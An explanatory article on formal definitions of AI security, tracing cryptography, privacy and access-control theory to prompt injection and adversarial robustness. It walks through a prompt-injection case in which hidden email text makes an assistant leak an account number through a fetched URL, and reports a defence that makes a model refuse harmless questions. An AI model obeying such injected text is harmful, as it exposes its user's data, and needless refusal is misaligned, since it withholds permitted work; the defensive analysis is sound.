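# Can AI Security Be Defined Mathematically, and Why Do Failures Arise Between System Layers?

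## What a security definition contains and what an AI system is made of

Research on AI security centres on two open questions: whether a secure AI system can be defined mathematically, and why so many failures arise between the system's parts rather than inside one of them. The scope of a definition links these questions. A language model may satisfy a definition that covers only the model, while the product around it leaks its user's data.

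A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or word fragment). It writes by repeating this step. An AI system is a model together with the data it reads, the tools it can call, the software that connects them and the environment it runs in. A model is an agent when it carries out a task by repeatedly choosing and calling tools, such as a mail program or a web browser. Agents act with their users' authority and on their users' data, so cryptographers and operating-system researchers now study them too. Researchers in both fields have argued for decades about what "secure" means.

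### Policy, threat model and guarantee

A mathematical definition of security has three parts. The policy defines what must not happen. The threat model specifies what the attacker can see, change and compute. The guarantee specifies how strong the protection is, for example whether it always holds or holds only with high probability.

The cryptographer Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, works through a small case in which all three are visible. A pseudorandom generator G takes a short random string, the seed, and stretches it into a longer string that ought to look random. Say the seed has 100 bits and the output 200. The policy is that nobody should be able to tell the output from truly random bits. The attacker is an algorithm D that may request as many strings as it likes, and either all of them come from G or all of them are truly random. D outputs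 1 if it judges that they came from G, and 0 otherwise. Cryptographers call a contest of this sort a security game, and they measure the attacker's success by its advantage:

Adv(D) = Pr[D outputs 1 when the strings come from G] − Pr[D outputs 1 when the strings are random]

Blind guessing has an advantage of zero. A generator that outputs 200 zeros for every seed is useless, and D can distinguish it by requesting one string and outputting 1 exactly when the string is all zeros. This gives D an advantage of 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰, almost the maximum of 1.

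The same example shows why the threat model has to limit computation. Even against an excellent generator, D could try all 2¹⁰⁰ seeds and check whether any of them produces the string it was given. Its advantage would be at least 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰. No such generator is secure against an attacker with unlimited time, so the definition is useful only if it excludes that attacker. The guarantee can then follow one of two conventions. The asymptotic convention requires every reasonably fast attacker's advantage to shrink towards zero faster than any inverse power of the seed length. The concrete convention gives a number for a stated amount of effort, and the user decides whether that number is small enough. Rogaway, who helped to popularise the concrete convention, accepts that it never lets us call a scheme simply "secure".

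For AI systems, the first difficulty is defining the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) argues that for a general-purpose system neither correctness nor usefulness has an algorithmic definition. Its example is an assistant that, asked for the user's next meeting, gives the correct but useless reply that it is the one after the current meeting. Rules about actions and flows of information are far easier to write down. A machine can check, at least in principle, a policy such as "this number must not reach anyone but its owner." *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from several universities and companies, uses policies of this narrower kind. A user, an administrator or a developer sets them, and nothing the agent reads can widen them. If they set the wrong policy, enforcing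 it perfectly does not help.

The threat model needs as much care. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) varies three parts of it: what the attacker observes, how far the attacker controls the model's behaviour, and what the model can do once it follows a hostile instruction. Whether an agent counts as secure depends on these settings. One agent in the paper is secure against an attacker who reads its messages but insecure against one who also sees when each step happens.

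### Definitions, proofs and failed attacks

A security definition states what it would mean for a system to be secure. Showing that a particular system meets the definition requires a separate proof, which will rest on assumptions. In a test, people instead attack the system and report whether they got in.

Tests can show that a system is insecure, but not that it is secure. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) wrote that if a "tiger team" tries to break into a computer and fails, one can state only that the system's security "is unknown", though no known team had failed at the time. According to Rogaway, cryptography was in a similar position until 1982, when people trusted a scheme because clever people had failed to break it. That year, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined message privacy, proposed an encryption scheme,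 and proved that it met the definition if a certain computational assumption held.

"Unknown" may be too severe, since a long and well-funded attack that fails is some evidence of security. The strength of that evidence depends on who attacked and what they knew, and for language models the record is discouraging. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, bypassed twelve recent defences. One was spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from its user's requests. Researchers had evaluated spotlighting on benchmarks of known attacks, which cannot show that every attack fails.

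Proofs have a different weakness, because they apply to a mathematical description of a system and someone must still show that the running software matches it. Anderson asked for a proof that the model is secure and a demonstration that the implementation corresponds to the model. Dongol's theorems about agents, which a proof assistant has checked, apply to software that satisfies seven assumptions. One is that a trusted interpreter runs the agent's plan, so the language model cannot skip or alter a step. If someone breaks an agent that has such a proof, the cause should be in the assumptions, the policy or the threat model.

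### Security and safety

Security concerns intentional harm, while safety concerns unintentional harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, the sender attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message. An attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key, to detect deliberate changes. A self-driving car may be safe in ordinary traffic but insecure because a hacker can take control of it remotely. A medical system may protect its records well and still be unsafe because its advice is biased.

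Suppose an email assistant misbehaves on one message in a million. That may be tolerable as an accident rate, but an attacker who can find a message that triggers the failure will send it, and the low average does not protect the person who receives it. Villa and colleagues therefore set two separate requirements. Completeness means that the system behaves as expected when no adversary is present, and security means that an adversary with stated powers cannot make it misbehave.

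The line is less sharp in enforcement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* asks for rules that hold whether a forbidden action comes from an attacker, a model error or a misaligned objective, and it treats the model as a possible attacker of the mechanisms that confine it. Villa and colleagues leave the model out of their list of malicious actors. For a rule such as "the account number must not leave", the wider view adds little work, because a check that blocks the transfer blocks it whatever the cause.

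Security policies traditionally protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011) defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability as ensuring timely and reliable access. These categories apply to AI systems with little difficulty. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes hostile text that makes an assistant forward private mail to the attacker (confidentiality), give a false summary of a source (integrity), or start a long, pointless task before answering (availability).

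### One request through an email assistant

In a test case from Dongol, Alice has an assistant that holds her private account number, reads whatever strangers send her, and can fetch web pages. She asks it to summarise her latest message. Dongol judges the assistant formally by comparing it with one that ignores injected instructions.

Alice's request first reaches the deployment layer, which consists of the servers, user accounts and permissions that the assistant runs under. There the system establishes that the user is Alice and gives the assistant authority to access her mailbox, her stored data and the open web.

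The connecting software, also called orchestration or glue code, then assembles the prompt, the text that goes to the model. It joins the developer's standing instructions, Alice's request, the account number and the body of the message. The body belongs to the data layer and is the only part that neither Alice nor the developer supplied. The attacker has hidden an instruction in the body, and it enters the prompt at this step. The instruction is for the assistant to fetch a page from the attacker's server, with the account number attached to the address.

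The model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. Markers may surround the message, but they are tokens too, and there is no separate input for commands. The model outputs text that requests a tool call to fetch that address. Nothing leaks until the connecting software recognises the text as a tool call and passes it to the web-fetching tool, which sends the request across the internet. The number is part of the address, so the attacker reads it in the server's log, whatever the page contains. The model then writes a summary, and Alice may notice nothing.

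This is a prompt injection, in which text in content the model reads makes it follow an attacker's instruction as if an authorised person had given it. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any attack that exploits the combining of untrusted input with a prompt from a more trusted party. Alice's case is what they call indirect, because the attacker controls a resource the system reads and never interacts with the system directly. The name recalls SQL injection, an old attack in which someone enters database commands through a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with prepared statements, which keep commands and data separate. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against expecting an equivalent fix for prompt injection, since training a model to prioritise instructions over data only adds that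 distinction on top of a technology that does not have it.

A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to produce something its provider's policy forbids, such as instructions for a weapon. Jailbreaks and prompt injections use overlapping techniques, and an attacker can put a jailbreak inside an injected message. But in a jailbreak the user attacks the provider's rules, whereas in Alice's case the user is the victim, and the text that harms her need not contain anything a provider would forbid. A definition written for one of these situations can therefore fail to cover the other at all.

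### Which component was insecure

The mail server delivered a message. The model acted on an instruction in its prompt, which is what people buy it for. The tool fetched the address in its input. A change at any layer could have prevented the leak, and each change has a price:

| Layer | Part in the leak | A change that would prevent it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Carried the attacker's line | Remove instructions from incoming mail | Loses legitimate text; fails when the filter misses one |
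| Model | Turned the line into a tool call | Train it never to act on instructions in mail | Alice cannot say "do what Bob asks in his email"; training may not hold |
| Connecting software | Passed the call on | Withdraw web access once the assistant has read mail | No web pages after that point |
| Tools | Sent the request | Fetch only from approved sites | Loses the rest of the web |
| Deployment | Put number, mail and web within one assistant's reach | Keep the account number out of the summariser | Loses tasks that need it |

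The question of which component was insecure has no single answer until someone states a policy and assigns responsibility for enforcing it. The policy here, that the number reaches only Alice, applies to the whole system. The fetching tool could not check it without knowing which digits in an address are private.

Opinions differ on where the duty should lie. RAND's guide *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* traces most real-world failures to the glue code rather than the model. It gives no counts, so the claim is best treated as a practitioner's judgement and compared with the record of real attacks. The NCSC describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that an outsider manipulates into using that authority on the outsider's behalf. On this view, the system should be designed on the assumption that the model can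 be manipulated. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* draws the same conclusion and treats the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Better models still help under this approach, because a model that resists most injections leaves fewer for the other defences to catch.

The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the security guarantee to hold. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* describes it as the totality of protection mechanisms responsible for enforcing a security policy. If Alice's safety from the attacker depends on the model refusing to follow instructions in mail, the model belongs to her trusted computing base, whether or not anyone intended that. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* would exclude the model and include the host operating system, the mechanisms that isolate programs, the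 policy, and a reference monitor.

A reference monitor is a trusted component that checks every security-relevant action against the policy before the action takes effect. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that implements it: it must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. He applied them to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time. The hardware confined each program to its own region of memory, but the operating system suspended that restriction while it worked on a program's behalf, so the mechanism failed the second requirement. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would fail the third, because with its supporting software it ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely.

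Both objections apply to Alice's assistant. Monitoring the web-fetching tool is not enough if the program that displays the summary also loads images from the internet, because an image's address can also carry an account number. Vassilev and colleagues list image rendering among the ways attackers get data out. A language model with billions of numerical parameters would also make a poor monitor, because nobody can yet analyse one completely enough to meet Anderson's third requirement.

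## What earlier definitions of security achieved and where they failed

Anderson's requirements apply to the mechanism that enforces a policy. They leave open whether the formal definition of "secure" matches what people mean by the word. Researchers in cryptography, data privacy and operating systems faced that problem decades before language-model agents existed. Some of their definitions became the basis of fields. Others were just as precise, but either insecure systems satisfied them or useful systems could not.

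### Semantic security

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. Early designers tried to make it infeasible to recover a message without the secret key. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) gave two reasons why this is not enough. A function that is hard to reverse on random numbers might be easy to reverse on English sentences, and an attacker might learn part of a message without recovering all of it. For example, if two people play poker over the telephone with encrypted cards, a player who can work out the colour of a hidden card has an unfair advantage, even without knowing which card it is. Richard Lipton had found such a leak in an earlier scheme for telephone poker.

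Their definition, semantic security, excludes all such partial leaks. It is a game in which the attacker knows the encryption procedure and how likely each message is. The attacker first chooses any function f of the message, such as the colour of the card. The sender then draws a message m at random and encrypts it, and the attacker sees the ciphertext and guesses f(m). Without the ciphertext, the best strategy is to name the most likely value of f(m), which is right with some probability p. The attacker's advantage is therefore

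Adv(A) = Pr[A guesses f(m) correctly from the ciphertext] − p

For the colour of a card, p is 1/2, so an attacker who guesses correctly 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.1. A scheme is semantically secure if every efficient attacker's advantage is negligible under the asymptotic convention, with key length replacing seed length.

No scheme that always encrypts a message the same way can meet this definition, including basic RSA, the public-key scheme of Rivest, Shamir and Adleman. The attacker can encrypt all 52 cards with the public key and see which result matches. Goldwasser and Micali therefore made encryption random, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts. In their scheme, the receiver multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product n. A number is a square modulo n if it is the remainder after dividing the square of a whole number by n. Anyone who knows the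 primes can quickly tell squares from non-squares. Goldwasser and Micali assume that, for a suitable class of numbers, nobody else can. The sender encrypts a 0 as a random square and a 1 as a random non-square. The sender can do this without the primes because the receiver also publishes one non-square, y, and multiplying y by a random square gives a random non-square.

The proof that this scheme is secure is a reduction, which turns any successful attack into a method for solving the hard problem. It uses a simpler game in which the attacker picks two messages and must tell which one the sender encrypted. Suppose an attacker's program outputs 1 on 90% of encryptions of ten 0s but on only 50% of encryptions of ten 1s. Changing the first message into the second one bit at a time takes ten steps, so at least one step must lower that rate by 4 percentage points or more. To test whether a number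 is a square, we put it in the position of the bit that changes at that step, encrypt the other nine bits normally, and run the program. If we guess "square" exactly when it outputs 1, we are right at least 52% of the time. Even that small edge over a coin toss contradicts the assumption, so no such program can exist. A second theorem shows that any scheme secure in this simpler game is also semantically secure.

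The guarantee is conditional on the underlying problem being hard, which complexity theory in 1984 could not prove. Goldwasser and Micali relied instead on some problems in number theory that had resisted mathematicians for centuries. But the proof replaces trust in a new scheme with trust in one well-studied problem. Evidence for the definition itself came in 1986, when the thesis *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* showed that three quite different definitions, two by Goldwasser and Micali and one by Andrew Yao, were essentially equivalent.

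The threat model covered only an attacker who listens to the traffic. An attacker who can also alter it can multiply an encrypted bit by the public number y, which turns a square into a non-square and vice versa. This flips the bit without revealing it, and the definition does not rule out such an attack.

### Differential privacy

In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, addressed a problem where some leakage is the purpose of the system. A trusted server holds records about individuals and answers statistical questions about them. Users should learn about the population and as little as possible about any one person. The definition compares two databases, x and x′, that differ in a single record. A mechanism M satisfies it if, for every such pair, every attacker and every possible transcript t of questions and answers,

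|ln( Pr[M(x) = t] / Pr[M(x′) = t] )| ≤ ε

Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues originally called ε-indistinguishability, limits how much one record can affect what anyone sees. Whoever sets the policy chooses the number ε, which determines that limit.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the question is how many of 10,000 patients smoke. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, changing one patient's record must not make any given answer more than 10.5% more likely. One record changes the true count by at most 1, and Dwork and colleagues prove that adding random noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric, sharply peaked curve) with scale 1/ε, here 10, is enough. The answer is then off by 10 on average, and by more than 30 about one time in twenty. If 3,000 patients smoke, that error hardly matters. Suppose an attacker knows the other 9,999 records and thinks the last patient, Bob, is equally likely to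 smoke or not. After seeing the answer, the attacker can be at most 52.5% confident either way.

The study can still harm Bob. If it links smoking to heart disease, anyone who knows that Bob smokes can infer that he is at higher risk of it. Dwork and colleagues do not count this as a breach of privacy, and the inference would be possible even if Bob's record were not in the database.

Cryptographers usually require leakage to be negligible, but here that would make the answers useless. Any database of n records can be turned into any other by changing one record at a time, and each change adds at most ε to the total difference. With 10,000 records and ε of one in a million, no answer could be more than about 1% likelier under one database than under any other, so the answers would carry almost no information about the data. The measure of leakage also matters. Dwork and colleagues consider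 a mechanism that picks one patient at random and publishes that patient's record. By statistical difference, a standard measure in cryptography, changing one record alters the output distribution by only 1/n, even though every possible output exposes a patient. Their definition excludes this mechanism because it limits the ratio between each output's probabilities under the two databases, and a record that appears in only one database has zero probability of being published from the other.

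Differential privacy became the standard of comparison for AI security researchers, and some now want an equivalent for language models, because it combines several properties that are hard to get together. Its guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows, so nobody has to keep a list of attacks up to date. Designers can meet it with a simple method, which is to find the most that one record can change the answer and scale the noise to that. Leakage also adds up predictably, even when a user chooses each question after seeing earlier answers. Ten counts with the noise above give ε = 1 at most, which would let the attacker's confidence about Bob rise to 73%. However, the definition does not specify which ε is acceptable. A mechanism with ε = 5 still satisfies it, though the attacker could become more than 99% sure.

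### Bell–LaPadula and System Z

Military computers of the 1970s had to keep secret files from users without the right clearance. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed a model for this that describes a system as a sequence of states. Each state records the clearance of every subject (a user or program), the classification of every object (a file), and who currently has access to what. In a secure state, no subject reads an object classified above its clearance. No untrusted subject can read one object while writing to another with a lower classification, since it could then copy secrets into the lower one. An access matrix, which lists each subject's permissions, must also allow every current access. A system is secure if all its states are secure.

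According to the model's "basic security theorem", a system is secure if and only if it starts in a secure state and no step adds a forbidden access or keeps one that has become forbidden. Many people took this as a reason to trust the model. In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985), McLean replaced the rule on writing with nearly its opposite and proved the same theorem, even though the new rule let subjects copy secret information into unclassified files. The theorem holds for any definition of a secure state because it follows from describing a system as a sequence of states. McLean adds that Bell and LaPadula do not seem to have claimed more for it than that.

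Two years later, McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, attacked the definition with an example called System Z. The system starts in a secure state and has one type of action. When a subject requests any kind of access to an object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest security level, enters the permission in the access matrix, and grants the access. No object is then classified above any subject's clearance, so every state of System Z meets the definition even though any subject can read any object by requesting access.

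Some defenders replied that the model implicitly included a "tranquility" principle, which forbids changing the level of an object in use and would therefore exclude System Z. McLean answered that the principle did not appear in the published model, and that one of Bell and LaPadula's rules for the Multics operating system violated it. A model that never allowed such changes would also be too restrictive to use. The defenders' reply itself supports his point, because it depends on a condition missing from the definition. The gap mattered in practice because the US Defense Department's 1983 evaluation criteria all but required a model of this type.

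McLean proposed a repair that restricts both the states and the steps between them. He was not satisfied with it, partly because it allowed a system to raise a subject's clearance whenever the subject had no files open. He also had no independent definition to compare it with, whereas the cryptographers had three definitions that agreed.

### Noninterference and declassification

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined security by what an observer can learn instead of by listing forbidden accesses. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, noninterference means that nothing one security domain does can influence the outputs another later sees. If we delete the commands issued by users with secret clearance from any sequence and run the rest, users without clearance must see exactly the same outputs as before.

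System Z fails the test. If a cleared user types a line into a secret file, an uncleared user can open the file and read it. If we delete the first user's command, the uncleared user no longer sees the line. The test also detects leaks that don't involve a forbidden file. For example, a secret program could signal to an unclassified one by filling the disk or leaving it empty, because the second program can detect whether its own attempt to save succeeds.

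Many useful programs also violate noninterference. A login screen that rejects a wrong password reveals something about the right one. Even Goldwasser and Micali's encryption violates noninterference, because the ciphertext on the public line depends on the secret message, although no efficient eavesdropper can exploit this. Dongol gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers any emailed meeting request with its user's availability. The user wants this, but it is a violation because the reply depends on private data.

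The usual remedy is declassification, which adds a release policy specifying what information may get out. For the login screen, the policy might allow one yes-or-no answer per guess. It would also need to limit the number of guesses, or an attacker could find a four-digit PIN in at most 10,000 attempts. Dongol objects that someone must write such a policy for each task. This objection is serious for a general-purpose assistant, whose developers cannot list its tasks in advance, but much less so for a login screen.

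Noninterference is also harder to check than a rule about single actions. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* points out that outlawing certain behaviours cannot capture security properties of this kind. Noninterference compares runs with each other, and no single run shows whether a different secret would have produced the same output. For the same reason, adding detail to a secure design can make it insecure. Suppose a program holds a secret digit, and its specification allows it to display any digit, whatever the secret is. An implementation that always displays the secret digit satisfies the specification but leaks the secret.

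### Whether anyone can check a system

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) had already found a limit on checking a much simpler property. They represent a system as an access matrix with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Commands test whether certain rights are present and then change the matrix. In one example, Sam creates a file called Data and gives Joe the right to read it. What they call the safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, can put a particular right into a cell where it was not before. "Safety" here does not refer to accidental harm.

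Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every access-control system. Rothstein (2005) outlines the argument in *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result*. An access-control system can be built to imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that works on an endless tape. Subjects stand for squares of the tape, rights record the symbols on it and the state of the machine, and each command performs one move. A special right appears only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could determine whether that right ever appears would therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing had proved impossible in 1936.

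Harrison and colleagues stress that the result does not rule out an answer for a particular system, or even an algorithm for a whole class of systems. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, gives a small example where the answer is easy. The only command that grants the right to read requires the person granting it to have that right already. Since nobody has it at the start, nobody can ever get it.

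Harrison and colleagues also gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change to the matrix, but called such systems "not terribly realistic". Even creating a file in their own example takes two changes, one to add the file and one to record its owner. The problem is still NP-complete for these restricted systems, so every known method can take impractically long in the worst case.

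Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper, one of which several textbooks had repeated. They corrected both, and the main results stand. They also found that the definition was ambiguous, because "before" could mean immediately before the command or at the start. If Sam can read Data at the start, removes his own right, and then gives it back, this counts as a leak under the paper's formal definition, although he ends with the same rights he had at first. Tripunitara and Li think Harrison and colleagues probably meant "at the start", and they show that the question is undecidable under that reading too.

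### Four tests for a definition

These cases suggest four tests for a definition of security. It should rule out known attacks, allow useful systems, and let someone check whether a system meets it. Its guarantee should also still hold when parts that meet it are combined.

Applying the first test means looking for an obviously insecure system that satisfies the definition. McLean found System Z that way, and Dwork and colleagues used the same method when they considered publishing a random patient's record. Applying the second test means looking for a system people want that the definition excludes. The second test matters because a system that does nothing satisfies most security definitions. Dongol warns that a monitor that denies every tool call would also satisfy the paper's criterion, so one has to check separately that the agent completes its tasks.

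Checking whether a system meets a security definition does not require an algorithm that works for every system. Goldwasser and Micali gave a proof for one scheme, and Dwork and colleagues gave a recipe for building mechanisms that meet their definition. A designer can also give up some generality and build only systems simple enough to analyse.

The two successful definitions compose well. Goldwasser and Micali's proof extends the security of single bits to whole messages, and in differential privacy the values of ε add up when analyses are combined. Some versions of noninterference, however, can fail when two systems that each satisfy them are connected.

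Semantic security applies only to sending messages, and differential privacy only to answering statistical questions. McLean doubted that a single definition could cover every system. He suggested that there may be several concepts of security that share only a "family resemblance", and that researchers should define security separately for each application, where their intuitions are more reliable.

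## Definitions of security for the model alone

Machine-learning researchers began with one narrow application, image classification, much as McLean advised. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, so a definition of its security has to deal with only the picture and the label.

### Image classifiers and the distance ball

Early in the 2010s, researchers discovered that they could take a photograph that a neural network labelled correctly, change the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and get a wrong label. The usual definition of robustness excludes this. A classifier f is robust at an image x, up to a distance ε, if

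f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The images within ε of x form a ball around it. A common measure of distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value. The policy is that the label must not change, the attacker may make any change that stays inside the ball, and the guarantee covers every image in the ball. A classifier that labels every image "cat" would satisfy this definition, so researchers count an image only if the classifier also labels it correctly.

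A ball contains far too many images to test one by one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that covers all of them and works for a classifier of any design. Randomised smoothing makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, has the original classifier label them all, and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the top label comes up with probability p_A, and the runner-up with probability p_B. The smoothed classifier's label then cannot change within the radius

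R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a fraction p of the area to its left.

For example, a classifier might have two labels, cat and dog, with colour values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.5. If 97.7% of the noisy copies come out as cat, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) about −2, so the radius is R = 0.25 × 4 = 1. At 84%, the radius would be only 0.5. Within a distance of 1, the attacker can change one pixel by the full 255 levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

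To prove the formula, Cohen and colleagues find the classifier that would be easiest to fool, given only the 97.7% figure. Its boundary between cats and dogs is flat, at right angles to the attacker's change, and two standard deviations of noise from the picture, which is a distance of 1 here. The attacker must move the picture that whole distance before half the noisy copies fall on the dog side, and any other classifier with the same percentage requires at least as large a change. Cohen and colleagues also show that the percentages alone cannot justify a larger radius.

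Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples, and the certificate holds with high probability. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the smoothed classifiers gave a correct and certified label for 49% of images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 67% for the classifier at radius 0.5 to 44% for the one at radius 3. Newer versions, such as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove noise from the copies before classifying them.

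Even this small problem remains unsolved. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. The most robust model labels only 75.28% of pictures correctly when an automated attack may change every colour value by up to 8 levels. On unaltered pictures, it scores 93.6%, compared with about 99.4% for the leading ordinary models.

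Real attackers also have little reason to stay inside the ball. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product that an attacker would need an undetectable change to defeat, and found no compelling case. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture as much as viewers will tolerate. A spammer composes an image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

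Distance is also a poor guide to what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but usually a large one by these measures. A standard ImageNet input has about 150,000 colour values. If the shift changes a tenth of them by 25 levels each, the distance is about 12, far outside a certified radius of 1. The certificate remains true in all these cases because it never covered them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found marked mismatches between robust ImageNet models and human judgements, so robustness does not mean that a model classifies images as people do.

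### Separating instructions from data

A distance ball needs an original input, and the stranger who writes to Alice's assistant can write anything. For language models, researchers have therefore tried to define security by the role a piece of text plays. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, treat a model g as a function with two inputs, an instruction s and some data d. Its output is a probability distribution over replies. They take a probe x, a short text that reads like a task, and add it first to the data and then to the instruction:

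sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures how different the two distributions of replies are, and E is the average over a chosen population of instructions, data and probes. A model that joins its two inputs into one text replies the same way in both cases and scores zero. An ideal model carries out the probe when it is part of the instruction and treats it as material to process when it is part of the data, so its replies differ widely.

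Nobody can calculate this score directly, because the set of possible replies is too large and many companies do not reveal their models' probabilities. Zverev and colleagues replace it with a test that needs only the replies. In one example, the instruction is to classify the sentiment of a business text, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" is almost certain to appear if the model answers the probe and very unlikely if it only judges the sentiment. The measurable score covers only the cases where the probe's telltale word appears when the probe is in the instruction. It is the share of those cases where the word does not appear when the probe is in the data.

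On 9,160 such cases, nine models from 2024 or earlier scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, and within a model family the more capable model tended to do worse. When the prompt told GPT-4 explicitly which block of text to obey, its score rose to 95.3%, though GPT-4 had also helped to generate the test. It still carried out the probe in the data in roughly 400 cases. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but afterward they carried out only 50.0% of the probes they were supposed to, down from 67.8%.

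Some of the same researchers then changed the model's design. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotate the embeddings of all data tokens by 90 degrees, so the same word enters the network differently as data than as an instruction. This raised separation scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, with little change in usefulness for most models. On one standard set of injections, the average success rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data alike and lack an enforced separation.

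The separation score has several weaknesses as a definition of security. It averages over harmless questions, whereas an attacker needs only one phrase that works. It also rewards a model for ignoring text. Suppose Alice asks for a translation of an email that includes the sentence "Please reply by Friday." The model should translate that sentence, neither obeying it nor leaving it out. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes these three behaviours and notes that existing benchmarks for prompt injection check only whether the model obeyed.

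A model that refuses harmless requests can still look very secure on a test that counts only obeyed injections. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) put two harmless exam questions into a single prompt. An ordinary Llama-3 model refused the second question 4% of the time. After fine-tuning with StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, it refused 90% of the time, apparently because it had learned that attacks come late in a prompt.

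The definition also assumes that someone has already sorted the input into s and d, and so decided which text is data. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." That sentence is data if the user wants a summary, but a valid instruction if the user has told the agent to do whatever the document asks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists a precise definition of separation as an open problem. It adds that hostile data can do damage even when the agent obeys no outside instruction, for example through the arguments of a tool call. A forged invoice with the wrong bank account contains no command, yet an agent that Alice has told to pay her bills may send the money there.

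### The strongest possible injection

Cryptographers avoid averages over known attacks by making a definition cover every attacker of a certain kind. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, do something similar in PIAtlas, their taxonomy of prompt injections. They fix the situation and the attacker's objective O, and define the attacker's goal as the highest success probability over all texts x that the attacker could inject:

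sup over x of Pr[ JUDGE(R, O) = true ]

R is the model's response, which can vary from run to run. JUDGE is a fixed rule that returns yes if R achieves the objective in violation of the policy, and no otherwise. If the best text works on 30% of runs, the attack strength is 0.3, no matter how many other texts fail.

This definition is stricter than those in cryptography in one respect, because it puts no limit on the attacker's computation. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens. A single text that always works would give the model the worst possible score, even if no one could find it. Even an excellent pseudorandom generator would fail a test that allowed unlimited computation. A definition closer to Goldwasser and Micali's would count only texts that an efficient search can find.

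Most of the policy is implicit in the judge. For jailbreaks, the judge is usually another language model, and *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three problems with this. Many judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless. An attacker may also be able to fool the judge. And a defence whose output filter resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because it blocks the replies the judge would have marked as successful attacks, and the judge overlooks the harmful replies that get through. Judging is easier when the attacker wants a particular action. For example, a program can check whether an agent sent an email to a given address without assessing harm.

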